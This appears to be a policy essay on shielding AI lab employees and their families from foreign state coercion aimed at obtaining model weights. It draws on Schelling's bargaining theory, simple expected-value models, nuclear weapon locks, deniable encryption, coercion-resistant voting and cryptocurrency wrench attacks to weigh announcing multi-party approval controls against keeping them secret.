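Denial normally protects the thing the attacker wants, but it can also protect a person. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), using the example of a buyer who gains by giving up his freedom to pay more. A house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying even one dollar more would now cost him over $21,000, so the seller must either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

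The same reasoning applies to threats. Schelling wrote that protection against extortion depends on refusing, being unavailable or being unable to negotiate. An engineer whose sister is in a foreign prison can refuse only by abandoning her. He could make himself unavailable by cutting off contact with everyone at home, but she would still be in prison. The third protection, being unable to deliver the weights, does not require him to do anything.

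Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives everyday examples. Some trucks carry signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and locks. Many universities bar instructors from changing a grade once they have recorded it. Some organisations require several signatures on a cheque, much like the m-of-n approval a developer would use. Schelling adds that assigning watchmen in random pairs both limits bribery and protects them from threats. Rotating a developer's approvers should have a similar effect, since an adversary would have trouble finding out in advance whom to threaten.

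He returns several times to the secret ballot, where secrecy has to be compulsory because a thug could force a voter to give up a right to secrecy. An administrator who can switch off the approval rule for himself is like a voter who is free to show his ballot paper. A voter could still obey the thug, and is protected because the thug can't check how he voted. But a state that receives a file can test whether the model runs, so the employee has to be unable to comply, like the truck driver.

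Schelling also points to a former English law that treated people who paid off coastal pirates as serious criminals. A government could copy it by imposing long prison terms on employees who hand over weights under threat. That might make some people more likely to resist, but it would leave the victim afraid of two governments, and an employee whose daughter is in prison may be willing to go to prison to help her. Limits built into the developer's systems don't depend on his courage or add to his fear.

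### Why the state has to know before it makes a threat

Suppose a developer has excellent controls and keeps them secret. An intelligence service picks an engineer, blocks his father's surgery and demands the weights. The engineer truthfully says he can't get them, but an engineer who could get them and wanted to protect his employer would say the same, so the service learns little from the answer. The weights stay safe, but the father still doesn't get his surgery.

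Schelling argues that obstinacy or disbelief helps only if the other side sees it before committing itself to the threat. He also explains that threats often begin small because a threatener can split a large threat into a series of smaller ones and carry out the first few to show that he means the rest. This fits the escalation that Harris and Harris describe, which begins with a relative's healthcare or career. The harm therefore starts with the first step. To spare the family, the service must already have heard, when it is choosing whom to approach, that no employee can deliver the weights.

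An intelligence service that learns an engineer cannot deliver the weights only after it has begun coercing him may still have reasons to continue. Schelling observed that a threat can be credible even when carrying it out gains nothing in the case at hand, because doing so makes future threats more credible. A service that coerces many people has a reputation for carrying out its threats to maintain. If it suspects that the engineer is refusing, it may punish his family as a lesson to others.

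If the service accepts that the employee can't comply, carrying out the threat would teach other engineers nothing about the consequences of refusing. So his inability still helps him somewhat, even if the service discovers it late. Schelling notes that once a threat has failed, both sides have an interest in finding a way out of it, though they may be unable to work together on one. The service would probably find it easier to restore a cancelled appointment than to release a prisoner and in effect admit that it had arrested her for nothing.

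Schelling's house buyer gets nothing from his bet unless the seller knows about it, but secret controls still protect a developer's weights, which are what it cares about most. Much of the extra benefit of an announcement goes to employees and their relatives, who don't decide what the company publishes. A security team that judges itself only by whether the weights leak could reasonably see little point in announcing anything.

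### The coercer's calculation

Deterrence theorists often write the attacker's choice as an inequality. In a version that Yamashita credits to the political scientist Alexander George, deterrence is likely to succeed when the attacker believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

Here p is the chance that the defender retaliates, C is the cost to the attacker, R is the damage it expects to suffer, and B is the benefit of a successful attack. The formula assumes that an attack either meets retaliation, with probability p, or succeeds, with probability 1 − p. That assumption suits an invasion better than coercion. A theft of weights might succeed and be discovered a year later, or fail and go unnoticed because the frightened employee keeps quiet.

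It is therefore better to give success and exposure separate probabilities. A state that weighs costs against benefits will try to coerce an employee if

s · V > C + d · L

where s is the chance of getting the weights, V is what they are worth to the state, C is the cost of the attempt, d is the chance of exposure and L is the loss if that happens, for instance through sanctions. All five are the state's own estimates, so an announcement can lower s only as far as the state believes it.

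To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose the weights are worth $1 billion to the state, the operation costs $1 million, and there is a 10% chance of exposure, which would cost the state $40 million. The right-hand side is then $1 million + 10% × $40 million = $5 million. The chance of success is the chance that the threat makes the employee cooperate multiplied by the chance that he can then get a usable copy out.

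| Invented example | One employee might get the weights out | No employee can do it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the threat makes him cooperate | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that he then gets the weights out | 20% | 0.2% |
| Chance of success, s | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expected gain, s · V | $100 million | $1 million |
| Expected cost, C + d · L | $5 million | $5 million |
| The state's choice | Attempt | Don't attempt |

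The state breaks even when s is 0.5%, because 0.5% of $1 billion is $5 million. The control can be imperfect, but it has to push the state's estimate of s below 0.5% for the most useful employee, since the state will choose him if it can identify him.

The control also reduces what a state gains from harsher coercion. Without the control (left-hand column), a state that could raise the chance of cooperation from 50% to 100% by arresting the employee's mother would double its expected gain to $200 million. With the control, the same arrest would add only $1 million, for a total of $2 million, which is still less than the attempt costs.

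To deter the state in the left-hand column through punishment alone, leaving s unchanged, a government would have to raise the state's expected cost to at least $100 million. Certain exposure would raise it only to $41 million. If the chance of exposure stayed at 10%, the loss from exposure would have to reach $990 million. A developer can't impose a loss that large, but it can reduce s on its own.

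Under this rule, the same controls deter less as models become more valuable. If the weights were worth $10 billion, a 0.1% chance of success would be worth $10 million, and the state would make the attempt. To deter it again, the developer would need to bring s below 0.05%.

Threats that take little effort cause a similar problem. An official can withhold a travel permit with almost no effort, and outsiders can rarely prove why he did it. If the right-hand side totaled $500,000, the state would try even at s = 0.1%. Harris and Harris place this mild pressure at the start of the escalation, so the announcement may protect families least at the stage where most cases begin. A service with a limited number of officers might still prefer to use their time elsewhere, depending on how busy they are.

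This argument depends on the state weighing the likely gains and costs of coercion. Schelling defended that assumption as useful for building a theory, but warned that the results might be "a good approximation of reality or a caricature" of it. An official who threatens an engineer to impress his superiors may not care much about the odds of getting the weights.

### What cyber-deterrence writers add

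Deterring hackers by threatening retaliation raises a version of this problem, because the defender has to know whom to retaliate against. The political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), gives the example of a theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase. Many people blamed Russia, but by 2015 the US Justice Department had identified the culprits as a criminal gang. Denying attackers any benefit doesn't require knowing who they are. In 2010 William Lynn, then the US deputy defence secretary, said that deterrence in cyberspace would depend more on this than on retaliation.

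A state can pass off pressure on an employee's relatives as ordinary bureaucracy, so the US government might never have enough evidence to punish anyone. The approval rule would still have blocked the export, which strengthens the case for announcing that no employee can deliver the weights.

Nye also argues that good defences discourage attacks by making them look futile and by using up attackers' limited time and resources. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* suggests that encryption may strengthen the role of denial over time. But Nye calls cyber defences notoriously porous and expects at least some intrusions by a major power's military or intelligence agencies to get through most of them. This weakens any announcement that nobody can steal the weights.

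The announcement about employees makes a narrower claim, which can hold despite this objection. If a state's hackers can take the weights unaided, the state has no need to threaten an engineer. The engineer is also safe if neither he nor the hackers can do anything useful. He is in danger when the hackers can't get in unaided but could with some help from inside.

Nye lists insiders among the three main routes for a cyberattack, alongside networks and supply chains, and notes that attackers use human agents to reach machines with no network connection. An intelligence service could demand that an engineer plug in a small device and leave the rest to its hackers. The threat would be worth making even if he truthfully said he had no way to export the weights. In the decision rule, s has to include everything the state could do with his help. A developer should test its controls against an insider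 backed by expert hackers before it tells a foreign service that threatening the developer's employees is pointless.

### What employees would gain

An announced limit would weaken the security case for screening staff by nationality. Vetting of the kind Harris and Harris recommend tries to identify people whom a threat could move. In the invented example, vetting aims to lower the 50% figure, while the limit lowers the 20% figure. Halving the 50% figure would cut s from 10% to 5%, and the attempt would still be worth $50 million to the state. To reach the break-even point by vetting alone, the developer would have to cut the 50% to 2.5%. It would have to turn away a great many capable researchers, and it would still employ people whose parents and children someone could threaten.

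The limit could also make it easier for employees to report a threat. An engineer who tells his employer that officials have visited his parents may fear that the company will see him as a risk and cut his access. If the safety of the weights doesn't depend on his loyalty, the company has less reason to do that and he has less reason to hide the visit. More reporting would raise d, the chance of exposure. In the example, raising d from 10% to 20% increases the state's expected cost from $5 million to $9 million.

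Supporters can also claim that the limit would reduce suspicion among colleagues. If it applies to everyone, including the chief executive, an engineer needn't wonder whether the person at the next desk could be forced to hand over the model. But approvers would still have to scrutinize colleagues' requests, and some might scrutinize requests from people born in China more closely. The company would also still have reason to worry about what staff know, such as a model's architecture. The benefit is plausible, but it may be smaller than it sounds and depends on how managers apply the rule.

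The clearest benefit is that an employee under threat has a true answer to give. Schelling pointed out that the truth is easier to prove than a falsehood, since a healthy person, for example, can ask a reputable doctor to vouch for his health. A frightened engineer can't bring in an expert, but if his employer has already said publicly that no employee can deliver the weights, he can repeat a claim that the intelligence service threatening him may have heard and had time to check. He also doesn't have to invent a story or keep it consistent over several conversations.

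OpenAI already trains its staff to recognise people who may be trying to recruit them. A developer that prevents any one employee from delivering the weights could use similar sessions to teach staff a short statement that matches its public one, so they know in advance what they can safely say. An unprepared engineer might try to convince a threatening caller by explaining how the approvals work and who gives them, which could put a colleague at risk.

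## The case for saying little about how the weights are guarded

A developer that publishes its approval procedure may endanger more people than a single engineer who describes it to a threatening caller. Critics of publicity think the developer should build the same controls and rely on them to protect the weights, but tell outsiders little or nothing about them.

### What a published design gives away

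A developer might guard its key with a 3-of-7 rule and publish the seven names, the make of its hardware security module, the software on its AI chips and the addresses of the buildings that hold the weights. A foreign intelligence service could then buy the same module and search it for flaws without the developer noticing. The service would also learn which controls it could not beat, and could put all its people and time into the others.

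The keyholders' names matter most for coercion. Suppose 200 employees could plausibly be keyholders and the service needs three of the seven. With a published list it approaches three people, but choosing at random it would approach about 75 on average before reaching three keyholders (3 × 201 ÷ 8). If each approach carries a 10% chance of exposure, as in the earlier invented example, the service has a 73% chance of making three approaches unnoticed and about a 0.04% chance of making 75.

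A real intelligence service would narrow the list by reading job titles on networking sites and perhaps bribing someone for an organisation chart. If that cut the 200 candidates to 20, it would need about eight approaches and would have a 43% chance of staying unnoticed. Keeping names secret would still help, but much less than if the service chose at random.

But secrecy about names does nothing for the people whom the service threatens by mistake. In the random case, about 72 of the 75 have no key share to surrender, and their relatives suffer anyway. Secrecy also makes attackers waste effort, which is usually pure gain for the defender because effort spent on the wrong target isn't spent on the right one. But when the attacker works by threatening families, the wasted effort harms those families.

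Saying little also lets a developer change its controls without anyone noticing. A developer that wrote "no employee" in last year's statement and "almost no employee" in this year's would reveal that its controls had weakened.

If a lab says little about its controls, a state must also guess how strong they are, and it may not try to coerce staff if it fears the controls are strong. Whether it fears this depends on what it already believed. Game theorists have worked out when this uncertainty favours the defender.

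### When a defender gains by hiding

*Choosing What to Protect* (2005), by Vicki Bier, Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson, models a defender who divides resources among several locations and an attacker who sees the division before choosing where to strike. Protecting one location makes an attack on the others more likely, which the defender can use to steer the attacker. In this model, the defender does better when these choices are public.

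A later paper, *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010), reports an important exception. Some defenders do better by keeping quiet or misleading the attacker if he doesn't know private facts about them, such as how well their defences work or how much they value the target. If he already knows these facts, truthful disclosure is at least as good for the defender as secrecy, provided it costs no more.

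In their model, an attack on defences of strength e succeeds with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e), and the attacker goes ahead if that probability multiplied by the value of the target exceeds the cost of attacking. The state in the earlier example, which values the weights at $1 billion and expects an attempt to cost it $5 million, breaks even at a 0.5% chance of success, which corresponds to defences of strength 199. Suppose this state can't tell a strong developer, with defences of strength 999, from a weak one, with defences of strength 49. An attempt would succeed 0.1% of the time against the strong developer and 2% of the time against the weak one.

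| | Half of developers are strong | Nine in ten are strong |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of success if all stay silent | 1.05% | 0.29% |
| Expected gain from an attempt | $10.5 million | $2.9 million |
| The state's choice if all stay silent | Attempt | Don't attempt |
| The state's choice if it believes announcements by the strong | Attempt only against the weak | Attempt only against the weak |

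If half of developers have strong controls, a strong developer gains by announcing them, because the state would otherwise threaten its staff along with everyone else's. Weak developers lose nothing, since they were already targets. If nine in ten are strong, silence protects everybody, because the state can't tell which developers are weak. Announcements by the strong developers would then expose the weak ones, since the state would infer that any developer that hadn't made one was weak.

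Zhuang and colleagues find the same two motives in their simulations. Some defenders hide to resemble defenders who interest attackers less, and others disclose or conceal to look different from defenders who interest attackers more. When the game runs over several periods and the attacker can see the previous period's defences, hiding works only once, because he can then tell what kind of defender he faces.

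The attacker also learns from the outcome of each attempt, though in the example it learns very little from a failure. If nine in ten developers are strong and the state's attempt fails, its estimate of the probability that this developer is weak falls from 10% to 9.8%. If the attempt succeeds, the estimate rises to 69%.

Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, points out that extra protection for a vulnerable site reduces the damage if someone attacks it, but may also signal that it is vulnerable and so attract the attack. He finds that the need for secrecy generally outweighs the need for protection when additional resources improve the more vulnerable sites no more than they would the others. The defender then divides her resources in the same way whatever she knows about the weak points. If the vulnerable sites are easier to improve,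 protecting them may be worth the signal.

An AI developer might have two data centres, one of which has older chips that resist physical attack less well. Doubling the guards there would reveal to anyone watching which site is weaker. If the extra guards would do little good, Powell's result favours guarding both sites equally. However, if an administrator can switch off the approval rule, the developer should fix that weakness, because it can do so easily and out of sight.

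Whether silence would protect today's developers depends on how secure foreign services think they are. The public record gives those services little reason to assume that most labs have strong controls. Harris and Harris describe staff claims that state hackers were regularly stealing weights, and in 2024 RAND thought the highest of its five security levels was out of reach. The situation they describe resembles the left-hand column of the table, or something worse, and favours an announcement by any developer that has strong controls. Foreign services may have better information than the public, however.

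These models also leave out harm to the people the proposal is meant to protect. In Zhuang and colleagues' formula, the defender loses nothing from a failed attack beyond what she has already spent on defence. A developer that also counts the harm to a threatened employee's family has a reason to prevent attempts as well as thefts, which makes secrecy less attractive.

### How much the attacker learns from each attempt

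Computer-security experts often say that there is no security through obscurity, while the military has traditionally said that loose lips sink ships. The law professor Peter Swire contrasted the two slogans in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), a mailing-list post announcing a paper that tries to reconcile them. His *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) examines the conditions under which each is true.

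According to *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), an account of a draft on the security blog Shostack + Friends, Swire attributes the clash to the different assumptions of an "open source" camp and a "military" camp. His model rates the relevant factors as high or low, without numbers. One factor, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack.

Hiding a flaw doesn't work for long in most software, because an attacker can probe the program thousands of times and learn from each attempt. Swire thinks secrecy helps a great deal in surveillance, where someone who doesn't know about a listening device has little chance to learn how to avoid it.

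An intelligence service can't threaten thousands of engineers to see which threats work, because each attempt risks exposure. This favours secrecy about the controls. But any engineer the service does frighten may describe them, and a single description could reveal most of what a published design would have. Bribed or planted employees could reveal as much, as could former employees who talk carelessly. Secrecy about the design therefore works best against a state with no source inside the lab, and a state that has already begun coercing staff may soon have one.

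Swire concluded that cybersecurity doesn't necessarily differ from physical security. Dave Aitel, who ran the security company Immunity, replied angrily, asking Swire whether he knew if someone had hacked him that day and whether he knew if someone had stolen his chair (Aitel 2004). The same objection applies to model weights. A thief who copies them leaves the original in place, so a developer may believe for a year that its secret controls are working when they have already failed. Outside experts who know the design have at least a chance of finding the fault first.

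Companies also keep secrets for reasons that have little to do with security. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire's follow-up, separates what helps against attackers from what helps against rivals. A developer with poor controls has a commercial reason to call them confidential, and one with good controls may want to advertise them to customers in more detail than is wise. A developer that says "We can't discuss our security" may be following sound advice from its security team or avoiding embarrassment, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

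### Kerckhoffs's principle and where it stops

Supporters of openness reply with a principle from the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. On this view, if a developer's controls would fail once an enemy understood them, the developer should fix them, because the enemy will understand them sooner or later.

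The principle works in cryptography because the secret is small, random and easy to replace. If a 256-bit key leaks, the developer generates another and encrypts the weights again. Knowing the method doesn't usefully help an attacker guess the key. Knowing part of the secret may not help either, as with a single share under Shamir's method. Under these conditions, publishing the method adds very little risk and lets thousands of strangers look for mistakes.

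Staffing, procedures and premises are harder to replace than a cryptographic key. If an intelligence service learns who the seven keyholders are, it can threaten them or their families. The developer can appoint other keyholders, but it has few people with the right experience and vetting, and the service may already know them. It can't easily move a data centre either. Partial knowledge also helps the service. Each name makes the next easier to find, and learning that one approver signs everything late on a Friday without reading it reveals a weak check.

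Some of a developer's controls satisfy Kerckhoffs's condition. Knowing that a cable carries only 13 kilobits per second doesn't help an intelligence service send data through it any faster. Secret sharing also stays secure when its design is known, as does attestation if the chip's signing key stays safe. A developer could publish the software that counts approvals and invite outsiders to attack it, keeping secret only the keys and the details of who holds them.

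RAND and the SL5 Task Force have described general designs, including sealed modules, waiting periods and isolated enclaves, in documents that any foreign intelligence service can download. A developer can still keep secret which of these it has built, where, with whose products and how well. Those details are worth protecting, but they are only part of how the weights are guarded.

### Announcing the effect: the American nuclear locks

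A developer can take a middle course between silence and full publication by announcing what its controls achieve but not how they work. It would say that no employee acting alone can obtain a usable copy of the weights, without naming the products, places or people involved in protecting them. The United States tried something close to this with its nuclear weapons in the 1960s.

The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, a secret document dated 6 June 1962, records President Kennedy's decision to buy locking devices for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether held by American or allied forces. These devices, later called permissive action links, stop anyone without the code from arming a weapon. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist at AT&T, says in the slide presentation *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* that the original worry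 was America's allies. But he also lists "rogue (or pressured)" American troops among those the locks guard against, and pressured troops are in a position similar to that of a coerced engineer.

Officials soon talked about such safeguards in public. In December 1962 The Michigan Daily (1962) reported a speech by John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, at an arms control symposium. He distinguished administrative safeguards ("you may not") from physical ones ("you can not"). His main administrative example was the two-man rule, under which at least two responsible people must be present whenever anyone operates or handles a nuclear weapon. By this distinction, only physical safeguards help a threatened employee, because they make him unable to comply with the threat.

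President Johnson went further in his September 1964 *Remarks in Seattle on the Control of Nuclear Weapons*. He said that the two-man rule governed every step from decision to destruction, that since 1961 the government had fitted several weapons with "electromechanical locks which must be opened by secret combination", and that it was extending the system. He didn't say which weapons had the locks or how they worked.

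The details of the locks stayed secret. Two months before the speech, the Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964) included the schedules for installing them, and the declassified copy still has passages blacked out. Bellovin, who never held a security clearance, searched libraries, filed freedom-of-information requests, and read technical publications from Sandia, a US weapons laboratory. Forty years after Johnson's speech, he concluded that he still knew nothing definite about how the locks work. So a government can announce that a control exists and keep its design secret for decades.

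The locks also seem to follow Kerckhoffs's principle. Bellovin infers from the safety literature that the vital secret isn't inside the device, so taking one apart wouldn't teach a thief how to arm the weapon. He reports that in 1971 the United States offered the technology to the Soviet Union, which declined. The offer suggests that the locks didn't depend on keeping the design from Moscow. The early versions were weaker, and a skilled person could bypass them with difficulty. Some weapons also carried false markings to mislead anyone without the manual.

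The precedent is much weaker as evidence that such an announcement deters anyone. Bellovin quotes a prediction from the declassified papers that the locks would "certainly deter" unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons, but he reports no case of somebody giving up an attempt because of them. Johnson was also speaking in an election campaign, to reassure voters that neither a madman nor a malfunction could start a war, rather than to dissuade a foreign intelligence service from threatening soldiers.

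Official silence about the details also hid some embarrassing gaps. According to Bellovin, in 1974 some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks, and strategic missiles in the United States had a launch code of eight zeros. Johnson's "several" was literally true when he said it, but a listener would probably not have expected such a code ten years later.

The exceptions caused the greatest difficulty. Johnson also told his Seattle audience that the release of nuclear weapons would come "by Presidential decision alone". That March he had approved instructions that let commanders use the weapons in certain emergencies. Bundy (1964), in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, summarises four such cases. In two of them, both defensive, a commander could act without contacting the president if the delay would make it impossible to stop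 the attack. An editorial note to the published memorandum records that on 22 September Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, told him that the Seattle position wasn't accurate and was open "to the charge of deception". Bundy preferred a statement acknowledging existing instructions for some very specialised contingencies.

Bundy's proposal was a middle course that would have admitted there were exceptions without describing them. But the government continued to guard the subject closely. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, describes the advance authorisations as among the deepest American secrets of the Cold War, so sensitive that even some writers of top-secret studies couldn't discuss them.

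A developer would find this kind of secrecy harder to maintain. The government could prosecute people who revealed classified facts, whereas a developer's engineers change jobs, talk to reporters and sometimes testify. If a former employee revealed that an emergency account had bypassed the approval rule all along, foreign services would have reason to doubt everything else the developer had said, and the developer's staff would lose the protection the statement was supposed to give them.

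### What to announce and what to keep back

A lab can decide whether to disclose a detail of how it guards the weights by asking whether that detail would make a foreign intelligence service less likely to threaten an employee, or only help it choose which employee to threaten.

| Fact | Effect on deterrence | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, including the chief executive, can get a usable copy alone | Removes the reason to threaten one person | Almost none |
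| Several people must approve, and nobody can switch this off alone | Explains why the first claim is true | Little |
| Exports and changes to the controls take effect only after a delay | Makes a quick, quiet threat look futile | Little, if the exact length stays private |
| The exact threshold and the number of keyholders | Some, if the threshold is high | Shows how many people to threaten |
| Keyholders' names, job titles and working hours | None | Shows whom to threaten, and when |
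| Locations, product names and software versions | None | Shows what to study and where to go |
| Exceptions and emergency procedures | Weakens the claim | Shows a way round the controls |

The first three facts are the core of an announcement, and a developer can state them in two or three sentences. The chief executive is worth naming because he is the easiest person to identify and outsiders will probably assume he can override anything.

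Whether to publish the number of approvals required is a closer call. A developer that requires five would deter more by publishing the number, while one that requires two would prefer to keep it private. But if the stricter developers published theirs, a foreign service would suspect that every other developer had a low number. Developers could avoid this by all using the same words, such as "several people", whatever their actual rule. This applies Powell's solution for budgets to public statements. The strictest developers would lose some deterrence, but staff at the others would not stand out.

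A developer can publish only the minimum length of a delay. "At least a day" is true of both a 24-hour wait and a two-week wait, so an intelligence service can't tell how long it would have to keep up the pressure.

Secrecy works poorly only for exceptions to the rule that no individual can deliver the weights. If a developer hides an emergency account that one person can open, its announcement is false and that person is in danger from anyone who finds out. The developer can remove the exception or narrow the announcement so that it is true with the exception in place. Auditors could check the unpublished details in private, and a developer may have to disclose more where the law requires it.

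An engineer who doesn't know who the keyholders are can't name them to someone who pressures him, and the system could send his requests to whichever approvers are on duty without identifying them. But a good approver asks questions before signing, and once she calls him to ask why he needs a copy, he knows who she is. After a few years, most of the researchers who work with the weights would probably know most of the keyholders. A developer should still keep the names private, because that makes an intelligence service's search slower and riskier, but it should set its approval threshold as if the service already knew them.

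## Whether a hostile state would believe the claim

If a developer says that no employee acting alone can obtain a usable copy of the weights, but withholds the products, places and names involved to avoid helping an attacker, a foreign intelligence service has only the developer's word for it.

### Why the developer's word counts for little

Any developer would claim that no individual can deliver its model weights, whether or not that was true. The claim takes only a few sentences on a website, and a developer with weak controls has the most to gain from it, because its staff are the ones worth threatening. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when making it requires nothing of the speaker and nobody can check it. A hostile state that knows a developer would say the same thing either way has no reason to change its mind.

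A developer can also make the claim sincerely and be wrong, for example because its security team doesn't know about an old administrator account that still has full access. Foreign intelligence officers may also judge the claim by how companies work in their own country. If nobody there overrules executives, the officers could find it hard to believe that the head of an AI lab can't get a copy of the weights.

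A threatened employee can't convince a hostile intelligence service just by saying that he is unable to get the weights, because an employee who could get them and was protecting his employer would say the same. If the developer has taught its staff a short statement to repeat, a junior tester and an administrator who knows of a security flaw will both recite it, and the service can't tell the two apart. If the service believes the claim, it must be because of something outside the conversation.

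### Proving that there is nothing more to give

Deniable encryption runs into the same difficulty. Programs such as VeraCrypt let a user keep two sets of files in one encrypted container, each with its own password. One set is harmless, and the other is hidden in what looks like unused space. The program fills unused space with random data, so nobody without the second password can tell whether a hidden set exists. A journalist detained by the police can give up the first password and deny that there is a second, but the police cannot check whether that is true.

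A program that can hide files behind a second password endangers users who have no hidden files. Such a user can hand over his only password, but he can't prove that there isn't a second one. An interrogator who knows what the program can do and is willing to hurt people therefore has a reason to go on hurting him. An engineer is in much the same position if his lab can't prove that its controls prevent every individual from delivering the weights.

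Cryptographers have used this kind of uncertainty to protect victims of coercion in voting. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) describes a scheme in which each voter receives a secret credential at registration. If someone threatens her, she makes up a false credential and gives it to him, or votes with it while he watches. The system accepts the ballot and publishes it in encrypted form like any other. During the count, officials shuffle the ballots and compare each encrypted credential with an encrypted list of the genuine ones, so they can discard the false ones without learning whose they were. She casts her real vote when she is alone. The scheme assumes that she gets time alone to vote and that nobody was listening when she registered.

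A coercer who threatens someone to get her vote never finds out whether she obeyed, so he can't rely on that vote. He doesn't need to trust what she says, because he can read the system's rules before deciding whether to threaten her.

A lab can't copy the decoy trick, because a hostile state that receives a file can run it, and would expose a decoy model by comparing its answers with those of the developer's public service. If labs handed out decoys, the state would also wonder what else each employee was holding back. But the coercer believes the trick because he can examine the system for himself, and a lab can let a state do the same.

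### How sure the state would have to be

In the earlier invented example, a state expects an attempt at coercion to cost it $5 million, and goes ahead if the chance of success multiplied by the value of the weights exceeds that. The chance of success, s, is 0.1% if the developer's claim is true and 10% if it is false. A state that isn't sure has to average the two. If b is the probability it gives to the claim being true, then

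s = b × 0.1% + (1 − b) × 10%

If the weights are worth $1 billion to the state, it holds back only if s is below 0.5%. That requires b to be above 9.5 ÷ 9.9, or about 96%.

| Value of the weights to the state | Chance of success at which it breaks even | Belief in the claim needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5% | 51% |
| $500 million | 1% | 91% |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 96% |
| $2 billion | 0.25% | 98.5% |
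| $10 billion | 0.05% | Even certainty doesn't deter |

These numbers are illustrative, and outsiders don't know the real ones. But for any valuable model, the state would have to be very confident in the claim to be deterred, because in the example an attempt is a hundred times more likely to succeed if the claim is false than if it is true. If the model is worth $1 billion, a 5% chance that the claim is false is enough to cover the cost of an attempt. Above $5 billion, the state wouldn't be deterred even if it fully believed the claim.

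A developer can lower the level of belief needed for deterrence by having other defences that would still make theft difficult if the claim were false. If the state thought its chance of success in that case was 2% instead of 10%, 79% belief in the claim would deter it at $1 billion.

Suppose the state starts out thinking that the claim is as likely to be false as true. To become 96% confident in it, the state needs evidence that is about 24 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. An announcement that every developer would make, whether or not the claim was true, wouldn't change the state's belief. If all developers with strong controls made the announcement, and only one in five of the others did, it would be five times likelier if the claim were true, and the state's confidence would rise to 83%. An attempt would then have a 1.75% chance of success, which is worth $17.5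 million to the state. If the attempt cost $5 million, the expected profit would still be $12.5 million.

The state could also test the claim by coercing employees, but it would learn very slowly. An attempt almost always fails if the claim is true, and in the example it also fails 90% of the time if the claim is false, because some employees refuse and others bungle the theft. It would take 31 failures in a row to raise the state's confidence in the claim from 50% to 96%. By then it would have threatened 31 people and, with a 10% risk of exposure each time, would very probably have been exposed at least once.

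### What happens to cryptocurrency holders who can't pay

For more than a decade, cryptocurrency holders have faced attackers who don't believe them. A holder controls his coins with a secret key, and anyone who forces him to use it can take them almost at once, usually for good. People in the industry call these crimes wrench attacks, after a webcomic about beating a password out of someone with a five-dollar wrench instead of trying to break strong encryption.

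*Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu et al., 2024) covers 105 attacks from news reports published between December 2014 and October 2023. The attackers succeeded in 70 cases and failed in 29, and the reports didn't give the outcome of the other six. The failures typically happened because the wallet was empty, the victim gave false access details or the victim refused. In all three cases, the attacker sees the same result, which is no money.

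About seven in ten attacks with a known outcome succeeded, so an attacker has some reason to think that a victim who says he can't pay will eventually pay. The true rate may be different, because many attacks may go unreported. Ordekian and colleagues also interviewed ten victims and experts, who described 11 attacks, and victims had reported only two of those to the police.

The *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report*, from the security company CertiK, describes a case in which inability to pay didn't save the victims. In October 2025 attackers lured Roman Novak, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, and his wife Anna to a supposed business meeting in the United Arab Emirates. The attackers tortured the couple in the hope of getting $500 million, and killed them both when the wallets held less than expected.

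Attackers often don't know what a victim owns or how he keeps it. Some of the people Ordekian and colleagues interviewed felt safe because they owned little. The researchers disagree, because many attackers choose victims for their connection with the cryptocurrency industry and assume they have money. Jameson Lopp, a security expert who keeps a public log of attacks, said in CriptoNoticias' *Preventing Wrench Attacks* that plenty of victims had left all their money on an exchange, a company that holds coins for its customers. An AI lab employee could run the same risk, because an intelligence officer may target him knowing only where he works.

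The attacks have become more common. The Block's *'A record year for wrench attacks'* gives Lopp's totals as about 41 in 2024 and 70 in 2025. CertiK (2026) verified 52 in the first half of 2026, 33 of them in France, up from 39 in total a year earlier. CertiK sells security services to the people it is warning, but the French interior minister's broader count for the same months was higher, at 77.

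Some cryptocurrency holders use a wallet that needs several keys to move money, much like the m-of-n approval a developer would use. CertiK recommends these shared-key wallets, along with delays on large withdrawals. Ordekian and colleagues recommend them too, and say they could help a victim claim he can't transfer the funds, but they didn't test whether attackers believe this claim.

According to Fortune (2025), the insurer AnchorWatch covers customers against wrench attacks only if their Bitcoin can't move without approval from several parties, including AnchorWatch. The company would have to pay out as much as $100 million if an attacker got the money anyway, so its requirement is some evidence that shared-key wallets reduce losses, though not that they reduce attacks.

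None of these sources compares how often attackers target people with and without shared-key wallets. Attacks rose while experts were recommending the wallets, but the sources don't report how many holders adopted them, and an attack that someone decided against leaves no record. CertiK does list changes in security practices as one possible reason attacks fell in May and June 2026, along with police pressure and delays in reporting.

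Two cases in Ordekian and colleagues' collection come closest to a test of whether controls help. Attackers forced the victims to start transfers, but the exchanges' 24-hour delay gave the victims time to report and stop them. The delays protected the money but didn't prevent the attacks.

Some advice may make it harder for victims to prove they can't pay. CertiK's report on 2025 suggests keeping a decoy wallet with a small, plausible sum to hand over. Ordekian and colleagues suggest that wallet makers could let users produce a false proof that a wallet is empty. Either might save someone today. But if they became common, attackers would stop believing that a wallet was empty, and a victim who had given up everything would be in the same position as the VeraCrypt user with only one password.

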